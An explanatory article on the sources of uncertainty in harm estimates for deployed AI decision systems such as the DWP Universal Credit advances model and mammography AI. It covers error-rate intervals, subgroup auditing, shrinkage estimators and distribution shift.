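# Sources of uncertainty in risk estimates for deployed AI decision systems

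## What a risk estimate for a decision system is made of

An AI decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or gives a prediction, score or recommendation to the person who decides. Benefits agencies use these systems to screen claims, hospitals use them to read scans, and lenders use them to assess applicants. A risk estimate is a figure for how often and how badly such a system will cause harm in use.

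A system still counts as a decision system when a human signs off each case. The Canadian government's rules on automated decisions cover any system that assists or replaces human judgment, even where an officer makes the final decision. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives the example of software that reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or denial. The Canadian rules also cover tools without AI, whereas Article 3 of the EU's AI Act reserves the term "AI system" for machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

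### Three systems, and who uses their estimates

Since 2021 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has run a machine-learning model on requests for Universal Credit advances, which are repayable payments to people waiting for their first benefit payment. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, according to the department's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. High-scoring requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them without seeing the score or knowing that the model made the referral. According to the department's fairness assessment of the *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), there were 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion.

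AI systems read mammograms, the X-ray images that screening programmes use to find breast cancer. Many programmes, including Germany's, have two radiologists interpret every image independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) covers the use of AI in the German programme. A British evaluation, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five National Health Service screening services, then ran it at 12 sites without letting its output affect anyone's care.

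*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists credit approval as an example of an automated decision. It also describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which some lending and hiring professionals received recommendations from an AI system and others received none. One version of the system corrected for bias and the other did not, and the 1,400 participants showed no tendency to prefer the fair recommendations. The study was an experiment rather than a test of a live lending system, but it used the usual arrangement, in which software makes a recommendation and an employee decides.

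The organisation that runs a system is usually the first to use its risk estimate. DWP relied on its own figures when it concluded that it was reasonable to keep running the advances model, though it also undertook to retrain it. Watchdogs then build on such conclusions. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into whether the same model discriminated by nationality. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) lists the fairness assessment, a site visit and classified information among the material the IMA considered before it decided to take no further action. Critics also use the figures. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reported the department's disclosure that over three years its staff had refused about 7,000 requests flagged by the model, for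 a direct saving of less than £5 million. A researcher at the Public Law Project, a charity, told a sister publication that this raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate.

Regulators attach legal consequences to the estimates. Under *Article 9* of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must estimate the risks, test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand, and judge that the residual risk, the harm that remains after human review and other safeguards, is acceptable. In Canada, a department's score on the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* places a project at one of four impact levels, and the level determines which safeguards it must have. An estimate can also be inconclusive. Amsterdam evaluated its 2023 pilot of a welfare-screening model and found fewer false alarms than under the old method, but could not determine whether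 the model discriminated, according to a project overview on openresearch.amsterdam.

### The formula

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. For a system that handles many similar cases, this becomes a product of four terms:

> expected harm = number of decisions × error rate × share of errors that review misses × harm per error

"Expected" has its statistical sense here: the average over many years like this one. The count in any single year will scatter around it.

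A hypothetical benefits agency uses a model to screen 100,000 applications a year. The model recommends approval or refusal, and an officer reviews the recommendation. In tests, the model wrongly recommended refusal in 100 of 5,000 cases (2%). The agency assumes that its officers catch 80% of these errors and miss the other 20%, so it estimates 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 400 wrongful refusals a year.

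**The number of decisions** comes from administrative records and is normally the most reliable of the four, but it has to cover the same decisions as the error rate. DWP's 1.4 million is a count of advances, not of requests that the model scored, and the department withholds the scale of the model's use under an exemption in freedom of information law. An outsider who multiplied 1.4 million by an error rate would therefore get only a rough estimate of the number of errors.

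**The error rate** usually comes from labelled test cases, for which somebody has established the right answer. The agency's 2% is the share of *all* applications in which the model wrongly recommends refusal. If 80,000 of the 100,000 applicants were entitled to the benefit, the same 2,000 errors would be 2.5% of entitled applicants. The choice of denominator can change a conclusion. DWP found that employees refused about the same share of the requests the model referred to them from non-UK nationals as from UK nationals (the ratio was 0.97, not a statistically significant difference). Per referral, the error rates for the two groups look similar. But the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, so per request they faced more than twice as many mistaken referrals, meaning those that ended in approval.

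Labels can also be wrong. DWP counts a referral as correct if the employee then refused payment. If an employee wrongly refuses a genuine claimant, the referral still counts as correct, which lowers the measured error rate.

A model can also recommend approval for someone who is not entitled. Statisticians call a wrong flag a false positive and a missed case a false negative. Lighthouse Reports explains in its investigation of the Amsterdam model that a false positive in welfare screening is an applicant whom the model marks for investigation without good cause. The formula has to be applied separately to each kind of error, and the 400 covers only wrongful refusals.

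**The share of errors that review misses** is one minus the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct. It is often the least well supported of the four numbers. The EDPS warns that organisations may assume human operators will notice whatever goes wrong. The agency's 80% catch rate is an assumption of this kind. Its 5,000 test cases provide no evidence about that figure because they tested the model, not the officers.

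**Harm per error** can be a sum of money, a number of weeks without income, or simply one wrongful refusal, which is the unit in the example. Values come from appeal records, cost studies or surveys of the people affected, and part of the choice is a judgment about what matters. Breast screening makes this plain. A false positive burdens the woman and takes up the clinic's resources, while a false negative may delay a diagnosis, as *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (2025) points out. In the British evaluation, Google's system detected 54.1% of cancers against 43.7% for the first human reader, and correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer against the reader's 95.2%. The detection rates, 9.33 and 7.54 per 1,000 women, imply about 17 cancers per 1,000 over the 39 months of follow-up. The rest is arithmetic:

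| Per 1,000 women, at a single reading | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First human reader | about 10 | about 47 |
| AI system | about 8 | about 56 |

The system misses roughly two fewer cancers than the human but raises nine more false alarms. Before a second reader reviews the results, it does less harm than the human only if a missed cancer is weighted at least five times as heavily as a false alarm. Few people would object to that weighting, but the accuracy figures don't include it, so someone has to choose it.

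Multiplying the four terms is valid only if each term is measured on the cases left by the previous ones. The missed share must be the share of wrong outputs that officers miss, and wrong outputs may be harder to judge than ordinary ones. The harm must be the average across errors that got past review. If officers catch the obvious mistakes but miss more harmful ones affecting people with complicated lives, an average over all errors will be too low.

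### Chance error and wrong assumptions

The agency's 2% comes from a sample of 5,000 cases with 100 errors, and another 5,000 cases from the same pool might have contained 93 or 108. This variation is called sampling error, and its typical size can be calculated from the sample. For an error rate *p* measured on *n* independent cases, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.02 × 0.98/5,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from about 1.6% to 2.4%. With the other terms held fixed, the estimate of 400 wrongful refusals becomes a range of roughly 320 to 480. This approximation works well with 100 observed errors but poorly with only a handful, which matters for small groups.

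A confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample, using a method whose intervals contain the true value a stated share of the time. That share is the method's coverage. If the agency drew 1,000 new samples of 5,000 cases and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 950 of the intervals should contain the true error rate. The 95% describes how the method performs over many samples, not the chance that the true rate lies between 1.6% and 2.4%, though people very often read it that way.

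For safety decisions, the high end of the range matters more than the low end. An upper bound is the high end at a stated confidence level. The 2.4% is a 97.5% upper bound, because a 95% interval misses the true value in 5% of samples, and the true value lies above the interval in only half of those, or 2.5% of all samples. An agency that accepts a 95% upper bound would add 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96 and get about 2.3%, or about 465 wrongful refusals.

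Four times as many test cases would halve the interval's width, giving a range of about 1.8% to 2.2%. But the calculation assumes that the test cases are a random draw from the cases the model will meet, that their labels are right, and that errors are independent from one case to the next. If an assumption fails, the interval can be centered on the wrong value, and a bigger sample only narrows it around that value. Its real coverage may then be far below 95%.

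Quite small failures in labelling or review can change a risk estimate substantially. If the people who labelled the agency's test cases overlooked a wrongful recommendation in just 1% of the 4,900 they passed as sound, that adds 49 errors and raises the error rate to about 3%, well outside the interval. If the error rate stays at 2% but officers catch 60% of errors instead of 80%, the expected number of wrongful refusals doubles to 800, while the sampling interval for the error rate does not change. Human review failed in this way in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax and benefit records between 2016 and 2019 and sent out debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume.

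Good design can make some assumptions safer. DWP kept one randomly chosen request per claimant in its analysis so that repeat requests from the same person would not count as independent evidence. It also sends employees a random sample of requests that the model scored as low-risk, to look for fraud that the model missed. Other assumptions become apparent only when the system is in use. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) reports that most studies of AI in breast screening test it at one site on one manufacturer's device. When the British team ran Google's system at its 12 sites, the new images differed enough from the earlier ones that the team had to reset the threshold for flagging a case.

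The sampling interval therefore gives the least uncertainty that the agency can claim. Four weaknesses add to it:

- Few data on some groups affect the error rate, because 5,000 test cases may include only a few dozen from a given subgroup, too few to pin down that subgroup's own rate.
- Conditions that change after deployment also affect the error rate, since the 2% describes the cases that the agency tested and not the ones that arrive a year later.
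- Reviewers who accept wrong outputs raise the share of errors that review misses, which the agency put at 20% without measuring it.
- Errors that occur together need not change the average of 400, but they make the error rate less certain than its interval suggests, because 5,000 related cases carry less information than 5,000 independent ones.

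## Risk estimates for groups with few cases

The agency's 2% error rate is an average over 5,000 test cases. Suppose 150 of those cases came from disabled applicants under 25, and the model wrongly recommended refusal in three of them. The error rate for this subgroup is also 2%, but it is based on three errors instead of 100, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 5.7%. If the subgroup also submits 3% of each year's 100,000 applications, and officers catch 80% of the errors here too, the agency should expect 12 wrongful refusals a year among these applicants, though the interval allows for anywhere from about 2 to about 34.

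Subgroups shrink quickly when analysts combine attributes. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients, the same size as the agency's. It included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and six of those 620 were Hispanic. Combining sex, age and ethnicity produced 32 subgroups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 patients. Analysts usually leave out subgroups this small or merge them into a category such as "other", so an audit can miss a harm that falls mainly on one of them.

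### Intervals for small samples

Each row below has an observed error rate of 2%:

| Test cases | Errors | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | 1.6% to 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.2% to 3.1% |
| 150 | 3 | 0.4% to 5.7% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.05% to 10.6% |

The standard-error formula that worked for the full test set gives a different interval for the 150 cases, −0.2% to 4.2%. A negative error rate is impossible, but the more serious problem is that the upper end is too low. The formula calculates the standard error from the observed error rate. When a sample happens to contain few errors, the observed rate is too low, which also makes the standard error too small. The resulting interval is both too low and too narrow. If the sample contains no errors, the interval has zero width.

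If the true error rate is 2%, about one in five samples of 150 will contain at most one error, and in those samples the whole interval lies below 2%. As a result, this nominal 95% interval covers the true rate only about 80% of the time, and nearly all of its misses understate the risk.

The Wilson interval fixes the problem by calculating the standard error at each candidate rate *p* instead of at the observed rate *p̂*. It contains every *p* that satisfies

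> |*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. Its upper end is the error rate at which only 2.5% of samples would contain three or fewer errors, and its lower end is the rate at which only 2.5% would contain three or more. Statisticians call the interval exact because its coverage never falls below 95%. But errors come in whole numbers, so the coverage is usually higher than 95% and the interval is wider than it needs to be.

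A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each error rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. With a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, three errors and 147 correct outputs give a Beta(4, 148) distribution. The middle 95% of that distribution is the credible interval. Anyone who accepts the prior can say that the true rate lies in this interval with 95% probability. A confidence interval does not justify that statement. The drawback is that the prior has more influence when there are few cases. A flat prior has the same effect as adding two cases, one of them an error, so the mean of the distribution is 2.6%, compared with the subgroup's observed error rate of 2%.

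| Method | Interval for 3 errors in 150 | Coverage if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.2% to 4.2% | 80% |
| Wilson | 0.7% to 5.7% | 97% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.4% to 5.7% | 99% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 0.7% to 5.7% | 97% |

The three better methods agree on the upper end, so an agency that wants an upper bound can use any of them here. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for switching between methods. The rule uses the normal approximation only if the subgroup and everyone outside it each include at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions, and otherwise uses a Bayesian interval with a flat prior. Applied to errors instead of decisions, it would exclude the normal approximation for any subgroup with fewer than 30 errors, including this one, which has three.

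### Groups with no observed errors

A subgroup may get through testing without a single error. Its observed rate is then zero, but its true rate need not be, and there is a short way to calculate the upper bound. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

> (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

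For small rates ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three.

With 30 error-free cases the upper bound is about 10%, and with 150 it is 2%. So even if the model had made no errors for disabled applicants under 25, the agency could only just have ruled out an error rate above the overall average. It would need 300 error-free cases to lower the bound to 1%. A 97.5% upper bound uses 3.7 instead of 3.

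The rule assumes that cases are independent. If they are related, *n* has to be the effective sample size, which is smaller than the number of cases. Pluto and Tasche's bounds for bank loans with few defaults also account for related cases.

### What a comparison can detect

Fairness audits often test whether the difference between a group and everyone else is statistically significant, meaning larger than sampling error would usually produce. A test's power is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size.

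If the model's true error rate for disabled applicants under 25 is 4%, twice the overall rate of 2%, the agency would see an average of six errors in its 150 cases from this group. It would need to see at least eight to find a significant difference from the overall rate at the usual 5% level, which would happen only about 25% of the time. The agency would therefore miss the difference in about three tests out of four. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the agency would need between 500 and 600 cases from this group.

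A report of "no significant difference" is therefore not evidence of equal treatment. An agency that wants to claim equal treatment has to choose a margin it considers negligible, such as one percentage point, and show that the whole interval for the gap lies within that margin. For this subgroup, that would take about 750 cases even if the observed rates were identical.

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) studied this problem by testing a procedure of the same name for auditing models that predict patients' risk of illness. They used simulated patients, for whom the true gaps between groups are known, with 12,000 patients for each of 16 conditions. They compared groups on 15 attributes, such as age and type of insurance, and on three pairs of attributes. The patients held back for testing fell into 78 subgroups. The median subgroup had 308 patients, 54 subgroups had fewer than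 500, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

Each error rate is calculated from even fewer patients. Roy and colleagues measured the gap in true-positive rates (the share of people with the condition whom the model flags) and the gap in false-positive rates, and used the larger. Only patients who have the condition contribute to a true-positive rate. Depending on the condition, they make up 17% to 38% of the simulated population, so a typical cell of 308 would contribute about 50 to 120 cases. The sample in the benefits example also shrinks if the agency measures wrongful refusals only among entitled applicants. If 80% of the 150 were entitled, 120 cases would remain.

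Such an audit can easily mislead, as the age comparison shows. The model's largest gap between age groups averaged 11 percentage points and was not significant for any of the 16 conditions. But the smallest age group had only about 30 patients with the condition, so the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. A 27-point gap by race was significant for 11 conditions, while a 19-point gap by food security was significant for all 16, because the smallest group had about nine positive cases in the race comparison and 123 in the food-security comparison. For race and insurance together, the smallest detectable gap was 102 points, which exceeds the maximum possible gap of 100.

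All of these figures describe a simulation that Roy and colleagues built, so they say nothing about the size of gaps among real patients. Their general power table also needs correcting before anyone plans a test with it. For groups of 1,000 patients it lists a minimum detectable gap of 4.6 points, yet gives only a 15% chance of detecting a gap of 5 points. The two figures cannot both be right if "detectable" means 80% power, as it does in the paper's own formula:

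> detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*)

Here *m* is the number of positive cases in the smallest cell and *p* is a reference rate, which the paper sets at 30%. For a 5-point gap, the formula gives an *m* of about 1,320, or between 3,500 and 7,800 patients in each group at the simulated rates of illness. The paper's text gives about 8,000, which is reasonable for the rarest condition, although the table lists 73% power at that size, not 80%. The detectable gaps in the table are two to three times too small. The formula assumes that both groups are equally small. With a much larger comparison group, the detectable gap would be about 30% smaller, so a separate calculation for each comparison is better than any general table.

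*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports another simulation, in which a classifier was set to correctly identify 85% of positive cases in a large reference group but only 70% in certain smaller groups. The test found this 15-point gap statistically significant in about 9% of runs when a smaller group had five positive cases, 52% when it had 30, and 95% when it had 120. In a related run, the test also found a significant gap in about 7% of groups that had none, so with five cases it could hardly distinguish a group with a large gap from one without a gap. Although 120 cases were usually enough to detect a 15-point gap, they may not be enough in the benefits example, where the doubled error rate is a gap of only two points.

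The paper also audits German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. Among about 31 subgroups in the test half of the data, it could certify an average of 0.3 gaps. The low number doesn't rule out other gaps, because the average subgroup in the equally large training half had only about 11 people with good credit, the cases that count for this measure. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating such groups as unresolved. This matters for the paper's own method of training fairer models, which corrects gaps according to the statistical evidence for them and so may barely correct a real gap in a very small group.

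### How small is too small

Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculated this size limit for decisions. If a scheme refuses 90% of all applicants, chance alone would produce 35 refusals out of 35 about 2.5% of the time, since 0.9^35 ≈ 0.025. Data from a group with fewer than 35 members therefore cannot show that the scheme disadvantages the group, even if every member is refused. The limit is lower when bad outcomes are rarer. If the overall refusal rate is 30%, it takes six refusals in a group of ten to show a disparity, and if the rate is 50%, it takes nine.

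Many audits avoid significance tests and flag any gap above a fixed threshold, such as 10 percentage points, whether a group has ten members or 10,000. Ferrara and colleagues compared a fixed threshold with a significance test that adapts to group size. They split COMPAS, a set of US criminal-justice records, at random 20 times and audited each split. For one small subgroup, the threshold flagged a violation in roughly half of the splits, so the result depended on how the data were split, while the test never flagged one. In census data, the threshold missed a gap in a large group that the test found significant. The test is clearly better for the large group. Its consistency is less informative for the small one, because it can find no violation either when the group is treated equally or when the group has too few members for a gap to be detected.

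### Searching many groups for gaps

An auditor who tests enough groups will find gaps in error rates by chance. At the 5% level, tests on 78 groups with identical true error rates would produce about four false positives on average. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one would be 98%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. It also makes real gaps harder to find. With 78 tests, the agency would need 11 errors instead of eight among its 150 disabled applicants under 25 to flag a gap, and its chance of detecting a doubled error rate would fall from 25% to about 4%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which both KAISEN and *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* use, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps it flags, rather than the chance of any false alarm.

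The largest gap in a long list also tends to be exaggerated, because it is partly the largest by chance. In KAISEN, the gap for race and insurance combined averaged 70 points, against 51 for insurance alone. The increase could reflect disadvantages that compound, which the simulation could produce. But 70 is the largest difference among 14 cells, some with only a few positive cases, while 51 is the largest among four. Roy and colleagues had not planned a significance test for the combined groups and do not present the figure as a finding. An agency can limit both problems by listing the groups it cares about before it looks at the results, so that a few planned comparisons are not held to the stricter significance threshold that dozens of exploratory ones would require.

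### Borrowing information from other groups

Analysts can get steadier estimates for a small group by using data from other groups. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) starts from two extremes, separate and pooled estimates. Separate estimates use only each group's own cases and are right on average, but for small groups they vary widely from sample to sample. A pooled estimate gives every group the overall rate, which varies very little but is wrong for any group whose own rate is different.

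Shrinkage is a compromise. It takes a weighted average of the group's own rate and the overall rate, with this weight on the group's own rate:

> weight = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²)

Here *s* is the standard error of the group's own rate, and *τ* is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups. When groups differ a lot or the group is large, its own data get most of the weight. Suppose the overall error rate is 2% and true rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Three groups that each have an observed rate of 4% would get the following estimates:

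| Test cases | Errors | Weight on own rate | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.20 | 2.4% |
| 150 | 6 | 0.43 | 2.9% |
| 1,500 | 60 | 0.88 | 3.8% |

If the assumption about *τ* is right, shrinkage reduces the typical error of an estimate based on 150 cases from about 1.1 percentage points to 0.75. To get the same improvement from new data, the agency would need more than twice as many cases from that group.

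Miller and colleagues refined the method in 2021 by introducing model-based metrics, which fit a Bayesian regression to a system's scores, estimate how the scores are distributed for each group and outcome, and derive error rates from those distributions. This works only for systems that produce scores. Herlihy and colleagues instead model the error rate itself. Their structured regression treats each group's observed rate as its true rate plus noise, and builds the true rate from an overall level, a term for each attribute and a term for each combination of attributes. A penalty pulls the terms towards zero unless the data support them. The estimate for a group of six Hispanic women over 80 can therefore use data from other women, other people over 80 and other Hispanic patients.

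SureMap builds each group's rate from similar components. It calculates each group's rate separately, sets how strongly each attribute and combination of attributes may move the estimates, and then shrinks the rates accordingly. It chooses these settings using Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates the squared error of a shrinkage method without using the true rates. SureMap can also use results from other organisations that run the same system, and they need to share only summary figures for each group. A benefits agency that bought its model could therefore use results from other agencies with the same supplier, though their applicants may differ from its own.

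Both teams report gains over separate estimates. Herlihy and colleagues tested structured regression on hospital records of diabetes patients, on recordings used to evaluate speech recognition, and on partly simulated versions of such data. It was considerably more accurate than separate estimates, especially for small subgroups, and also more accurate than model-based metrics. Khodak and colleagues tested SureMap on speech recognition and on tabular data. With data from a single organisation, it matched strong competing methods and was clearly better in some settings with combined attributes. Adding data from even one other organisation improved it further, and this version was the only method that consistently beat both the separate and the pooled estimates.

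These results are averages over groups. SureMap's main measure of accuracy, for example, is the mean absolute error across all groups in a dataset. A method can do well on that measure and still be badly wrong about one unusual group, which may be the one an agency most needs to know about.

### When pooling hides a group that differs

Suppose the true error rate for disabled applicants under 25 is 6%, three times the average, and the test set contains the expected nine errors in 150 cases. The three ways of estimating the rate then give very different numbers of wrongful refusals:

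| Estimate | Error rate | Wrongful refusals a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 2% | 12 |
| Shrunken | 3.7% | 22 |
| Separate | 6% | 36 |

The shrunken estimate is too low by 14 refusals a year. Under the same assumptions, its interval runs from about 2.3% to 5.2%, which excludes the true rate. The exact interval from the subgroup's own cases, 2.8% to 11.1%, is far wider but contains the true rate. For a group like this, shrinkage increases the typical error from 1.9 to 2.4 percentage points.

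The error comes from assuming that true rates vary by only about a percentage point. An agency can test that assumption by checking whether its groups' observed rates differ more than sampling error would explain. If a group's true rate were 2%, nine or more errors in 150 cases would occur only about 0.3% of the time, so the check would probably detect a problem in a group with nine. It would not detect one in a group with one error in 15 cases, even though that rate is nearly 7%. The check therefore has the least power for the smallest groups, which most need to borrow data from other groups.

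Risk estimates for combinations of attributes are particularly prone to error. If a system's average error rate is 2%, and the rate is 1 point higher for disabled applicants and 0.5 points higher for those under 25, a statistical model that adds the two effects predicts 3.5% for people who are both. Any harm beyond that appears only in the combination term, which the penalty pulls towards zero. Such harm might arise because the system misreads the records of people moving from child to adult disability benefits. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the word "intersectionality" for disadvantage of this kind, arguing that discrimination against Black women cannot be understood as race discrimination or sex discrimination alone.

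Herlihy and colleagues use goodness-of-fit tests to check whether separate effects for each attribute explain the differences or whether combinations matter too. These tests are useful but have the same limits on power as any other comparison. A sensible practice is to publish the separate rate, its exact interval and the number of cases alongside any shrunken estimate, so that readers can see how much of a reassuring figure came from the group's own data. For an upper bound on harm to one group, the exact interval is safer unless the agency has good reason to think the group resembles the others.

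### When nobody recorded the group

All of these methods require the agency to know who belongs to which group. DWP could calculate how much more often its model referred non-UK nationals only because it could identify them. An agency still needs to record an attribute for testing even if the model does not use it. None of the models in KAISEN used any of the 15 attributes, but large gaps appeared because other features of the patients' records were correlated with those attributes. Roy and colleagues add that in real health records these attributes are often missing or badly coded.

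Partial records also make a subgroup's error rate uncertain, because analysts can't tell which errors affected its members. For example, the agency's disability question might be optional. Besides the 150 known disabled applicants under 25, the test set might include 200 people under 25 who left the question blank, with ten model errors among them. If a survey suggests that about 50 of the 200 are disabled, the subgroup has about 200 members, but the agency doesn't know how many of the ten errors affected them. If none did, the subgroup's error rate is 3/200, or 1.5%. If all ten did, it is 13/200, or 6.5%. Sampling error widens the range to about 0.3% to 10.9%. More test cases would reduce the sampling error but not the gap between 1.5% and 6.5% if people kept skipping the question at the same rate. Analysts often drop the blanks, which is safe only if people who skip the question suffer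 errors as often as those who answer it.

Some auditors infer the missing attribute from a proxy, such as name or postcode. Wrong guesses usually make the gap between groups look smaller. If the true error rate is 6% inside a group and 2% outside it, and only half the people assigned to the group belong there, the group's measured rate will be 4% and the gap will appear to be two percentage points instead of four. This assumes that the proxy's errors are independent of the model's. If both depend on postcode, for example, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

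A public body can therefore complete an evaluation without settling whether its system treats groups equally, as Amsterdam did with its welfare-screening model. The agency can collect the missing attribute from a random sample of consenting applicants and test extra cases from small groups. Where that is impossible, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends examining the decision process: which features the system uses, how a protected attribute could affect the outcome through them, and what staff do in practice. In the benefits example, an auditor might learn that the model treats gaps in employment as a warning sign and that disabled applicants often have such gaps. That would be a reason to expect more wrongful refusals among them, but it wouldn't give a rate, and the agency would still have to decide which risk tier suits a group it has not measured.

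## Error rates that change after deployment

The agency measured its 2% error rate on past applications and uses it to predict errors on future ones. That prediction can be wrong if the new applications differ from the tested ones, a difference statisticians call distribution shift. It can develop gradually or appear as soon as an organisation moves a system to a new place, such as a hospital with sicker patients.

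### Three kinds of shift

The simplest shift is a change in the mix of cases. Suppose the model makes errors on 1% of simple applications and 6% of complex ones, such as those from people with several jobs. In the test set, 80% of applications were simple and 20% complex, so the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%. If a recession then changes the split to 50/50, the overall rate rises to 3.5%. If officers still catch 80% of the errors, expected wrongful refusals rise from 400 to 700 a year, even though the model is as accurate as before on each type of application.

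A change in the share of complex applications can even reverse a gap between groups. If 10% of the test applications from people under 25 were complex, compared with 22% of those from everyone else, the error rates would be 1.5% for the younger group and 2.1% for the older one. If the shares in live use were 40% and 20%, the error rates would be 3% and 2%. A fairness result from development data may therefore not hold in use. This is a good reason to run a pilot on live cases, though a pilot can be inconclusive, as Amsterdam's was.

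The frequency of outcomes can also change. The agency's model wrongly recommends refusal for 2.5% of entitled applicants, who make up 80% of all applicants, so these errors affect 2% of all applications. If a publicity campaign raised the entitled share to 90%, and entitled applicants otherwise looked the same as before, the figure would rise to 2.25%. If the share fell to 60%, the figure would drop to 1.5%, but a larger share of applicants would be people the model could wrongly recommend for approval.

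A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is harder to spot. For example, the government might raise the savings limit for the benefit when 1% of applicants have savings between the old limit and the new one. The model would keep recommending that these people be refused, which was correct under the old limit but would now be wrong. Its error rate would rise from 2% to 3%, even though the applications would look the same as before.

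In the usual notation, *X* is the information that the system receives about a case and *Y* is the right answer:

| Name | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(*X*), the mix of cases | P(*Y* given *X*) |
| Label shift | P(*Y*), the frequency of outcomes | P(*X* given *Y*) |
| Concept shift | P(*Y* given *X*), the right answer for a given case | Possibly P(*X*) |

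Real changes often don't fit neatly into a single type of shift. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of a disease that becomes more common in an epidemic while mutations and vaccines alter its symptoms. Podkopaev and Ramdas also argue that the type of shift matters less than whether it does harm. In one of their simulations, the share of cases in one class falls from 70% to 30%, but the model remains accurate because the two classes are so easy to tell apart.

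### Reweighting the test data

When only the mix of cases has changed, the agency can correct its estimate without establishing any new right answers. It gives each test case a weight:

> *w* = share of live cases of this type / share of test cases of this type

The estimated live error rate is then a weighted average over the *n* test cases, where *e* is 1 if the model was wrong on a case and 0 otherwise:

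> error rate = (*w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*e*ₙ)/*n*

The 5,000 test cases include 4,000 simple applications with 40 errors and 1,000 complex ones with 60. Simple cases get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and complex cases get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted number of errors is 25 + 150 = 175, so the weighted error rate is 175/5,000 = 3.5%. With two types of case, the agency can find the live shares by counting. With dozens of features, analysts usually train a second model to distinguish test cases from live ones and convert its probabilities into weights.

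The cost is a loss of information. Complex cases make up a fifth of the test set but now contribute 150 of the 175 weighted errors, so chance variation in those 1,000 cases has a larger effect on the result. If every result *e* has the same variance *σ*², the variance of the weighted average is *σ*² × Σ*w*²/(Σ*w*)². An ordinary average would have the same variance with this many cases:

> effective sample size = (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*²

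Here the effective sample size is 5,000²/7,812.5 = 3,200. Even this figure slightly overstates the precision of the estimate, because errors are more common in complex cases, so results for those cases vary more. The 95% interval runs from about 2.7% to 4.3%, whereas 3,200 equally weighted cases would give 2.9% to 4.1%.

The loss is far greater when the test set contains few cases of a type that is common in use. If only 50 of the 5,000 test applications had been complex, with three errors among them, each complex application would need a weight of 50. The effective sample size would fall to about 200, and the interval for the overall rate would run from roughly 1% to 9%, because the estimate would depend almost entirely on those three errors.

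### Cases unlike any in the test

Reweighting cannot help at all with a type of case that is missing from the test set, because the formula would divide by zero. The agency can still calculate a worst case. Suppose 5% of live applications resemble nothing it tested, perhaps because they come from a newly eligible group. If the 2% error rate holds for the other 95%, the overall rate is highest when the model is wrong on every unfamiliar case:

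> 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 100% = 6.9%

The lowest possible rate is 1.9%, if the model makes no errors on the unfamiliar cases. Using the upper bound of 2.4% for familiar cases instead of the 2% estimate raises the worst case to 7.3%.

Testing a small number of unfamiliar applications can quickly narrow this range. If the agency establishes the right answer for 30 of them, chosen at random, and finds that the model made no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on the error rate for unfamiliar applications. Those applications then add at most 0.5 percentage points to the overall error rate, which lowers the worst case from 6.9% to 2.4%. An agency with a limited budget for checking cases will often learn more from these 30 than from hundreds of familiar ones.

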